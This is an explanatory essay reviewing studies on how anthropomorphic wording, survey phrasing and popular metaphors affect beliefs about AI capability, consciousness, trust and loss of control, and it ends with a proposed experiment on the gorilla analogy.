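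Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading anthropomorphic language makes people use it themselves, which could cause it to spread. They asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and counted the anthropomorphic phrases. For language models, they found strong evidence that people's use of such phrases did not differ between the two versions of the articles. They also say there is strong evidence that the Doomsday articles increased it, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

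### What one reading can't show

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that hearing every day for years that AI "thinks" and "wants" things might change people's minds in a way that reading three articles does not. They also acknowledge that their participants, who were American and fairly young, may not represent everyone. Nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot, so many probably already had opinions about AI that a few verbs were unlikely to change. Wording may have had more influence in 2022, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot.

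An effect too small for this study to detect could still matter. As a rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. The combined comparison had about 360 people in each group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would have required about 1,600 in each group. If opinion is evenly split, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves about four people in 100 from one side to the other, which could decide a close vote.

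Critics of anthropomorphic language usually claim that it inflates people's estimates of what AI can do and distorts policy. If people who carefully read several pages of such language end up with nearly the same beliefs as everyone else, the critics need evidence that the effect builds up over time. So far, they have mostly assumed that it does.

### Experts and the wording of questions

The largest effect of wording in this field was found among experts. In a 2023 survey of over 2,000 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some, chosen at random, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median dates for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, which are the dates Aguilera Briones cites.

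Both questions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. This counts against the explanation that the researchers expected machines to be able to do the work long before people let them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks.

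The context may have mattered as much as the word "occupation". Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers considered particular ones, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

The 69-year gap suggests that many of the experts had no settled belief and worked out an answer on the spot, so their answers depended on what the question brought to mind. It is not evidence that the wording changed what they believed. The experts were assigned their question at random, so neither group's date is a better measure of what experts think. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that both dates are probably outdated, but the gap between them is still good evidence of how wording affects answers.

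*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided terms like "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought these would associate the survey with particular groups or opinions. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as a machine that matches or beats a "typical human" at "most human professions". One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

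Half of those who gave a date thought there was at least an even chance of such machines by 2040. At a conference in 2006, 82% of those who voted said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist. The more modest definition may explain the difference, but the two surveys also had different respondents and took place in different years. Only random assignment, as in the 2023 survey, can separate the effect of the question from everything else.

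### The metaphors people choose

Experiments give people a metaphor. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own. Between May 2023 and August 2024, nearly 12,000 Americans completed a sentence beginning "AI is like". The researchers sorted most of the answers into 20 groups, and no group was dominant:

| Metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
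| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Child | 4% |
| Friend | 2% |
| Lifeform that may grow beyond human control | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

The lifeform metaphor, the closest to runaway AI, was rare and did not become significantly more common. Many people who used it meant only that AI grows, like a tree.

To measure how human each metaphor made AI seem, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it" in the same sentence. "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as an anthropomorphic metaphor. They measured warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words such as "friendly" or "capable". This method makes some odd mistakes, such as giving "Shoddy thief" a positive score for warmth. Such errors may largely cancel out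 over thousands of answers, but the scores for individual answers aren't reliable.

Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more anthropomorphic and 41% warmer. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, and "computer" and "search engine" less common. The average score for competence fell by 8%, although AI systems became much more capable in those months. People's metaphors therefore seem a poor guide to progress in AI. They may better reflect how people use it, since someone who chats with a program every day has more reason to call it a friend.

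People tended to trust AI more if their metaphors for it were warm or suggested competence, or if they compared it to a brain or a god. Those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Demographic differences and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

Cheng and colleagues say that they can't establish cause and effect from their data, so the results aren't proof that calling AI a friend makes people trust it. People who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, and a good or bad experience with a chatbot could affect both the metaphor and the trust. Everyone also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so choosing one could have influenced their answers.

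Cheng and colleagues still advise designers to choose their metaphors carefully, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". They cite the experiments on crime as evidence that metaphors change behaviour, but don't mention the failed replications. Their advice may be right, but it assumes an effect that the experiments with matched articles looked for and mostly did not find.

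### Public beliefs about conscious AI

In a nationally representative survey of Americans in 2023, about one in five said that some AI systems were already sentient. In another study that year, by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT.

These results may be compatible, because the questions were different. The first asked people whether they agreed with a statement. The second used a scale from 1 to 100, and anyone who chose more than the minimum counted towards the two thirds. Someone who thinks ChatGPT very probably has no experiences, but isn't certain, could say no to the first question and still choose 5 on the scale. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't show that most people think AI is conscious. Both results also date from when the public had little experience with chatbots, so they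 may not reflect what people think now.

Using the 2023 survey, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some kinds of it, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. Of all respondents, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. The figures are close, so sentience is probably not people's only worry.

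Even a strong correlation between thinking AI conscious and fearing it would be hard to interpret. Some people may fear a conscious machine because they expect it to resent us, a motive of the kind Searle thought only a conscious being could have. Others may be impressed by what AI can do and conclude both that it is conscious and that it is dangerous. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could give two groups the same account of what a system can do, and tell only one group that some scientists think it may have experiences. If that group became more worried about losing control, the belief in consciousness would be the cause.

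### The untested analogies

None of these experiments tests the analogies people use to argue about runaway AI, such as those with gorillas, explosions and electricity. The Doomsday articles come closest, because they compare AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. But the articles also discussed hacking, false information and blackmail, so we can't tell whether the comparison had any effect.

Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. A metaphor such as "AI is to us as we are to gorillas" might affect opinions quite differently, because people can check the claim that "AI may take your job", while the metaphor mostly leaves them to draw their own conclusion.

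A good experiment on the gorilla analogy would need four versions of the same article: one with only the analogy, one with only the reasoning behind it (people dominate other apes because of abilities that AI may come to exceed), one with both, and one with neither. If the analogy persuades people only when the reasoning comes with it, they are responding to an argument, and critics should answer that argument instead of complaining about the metaphor. If the analogy works just as well alone, the critics' complaint is justified. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations between any two versions would take about 6,400 people, roughly half as many as supplied metaphors for Cheng and colleagues' study. Participants should answer the same questions about loss of control before reading, after reading, and again a month later.
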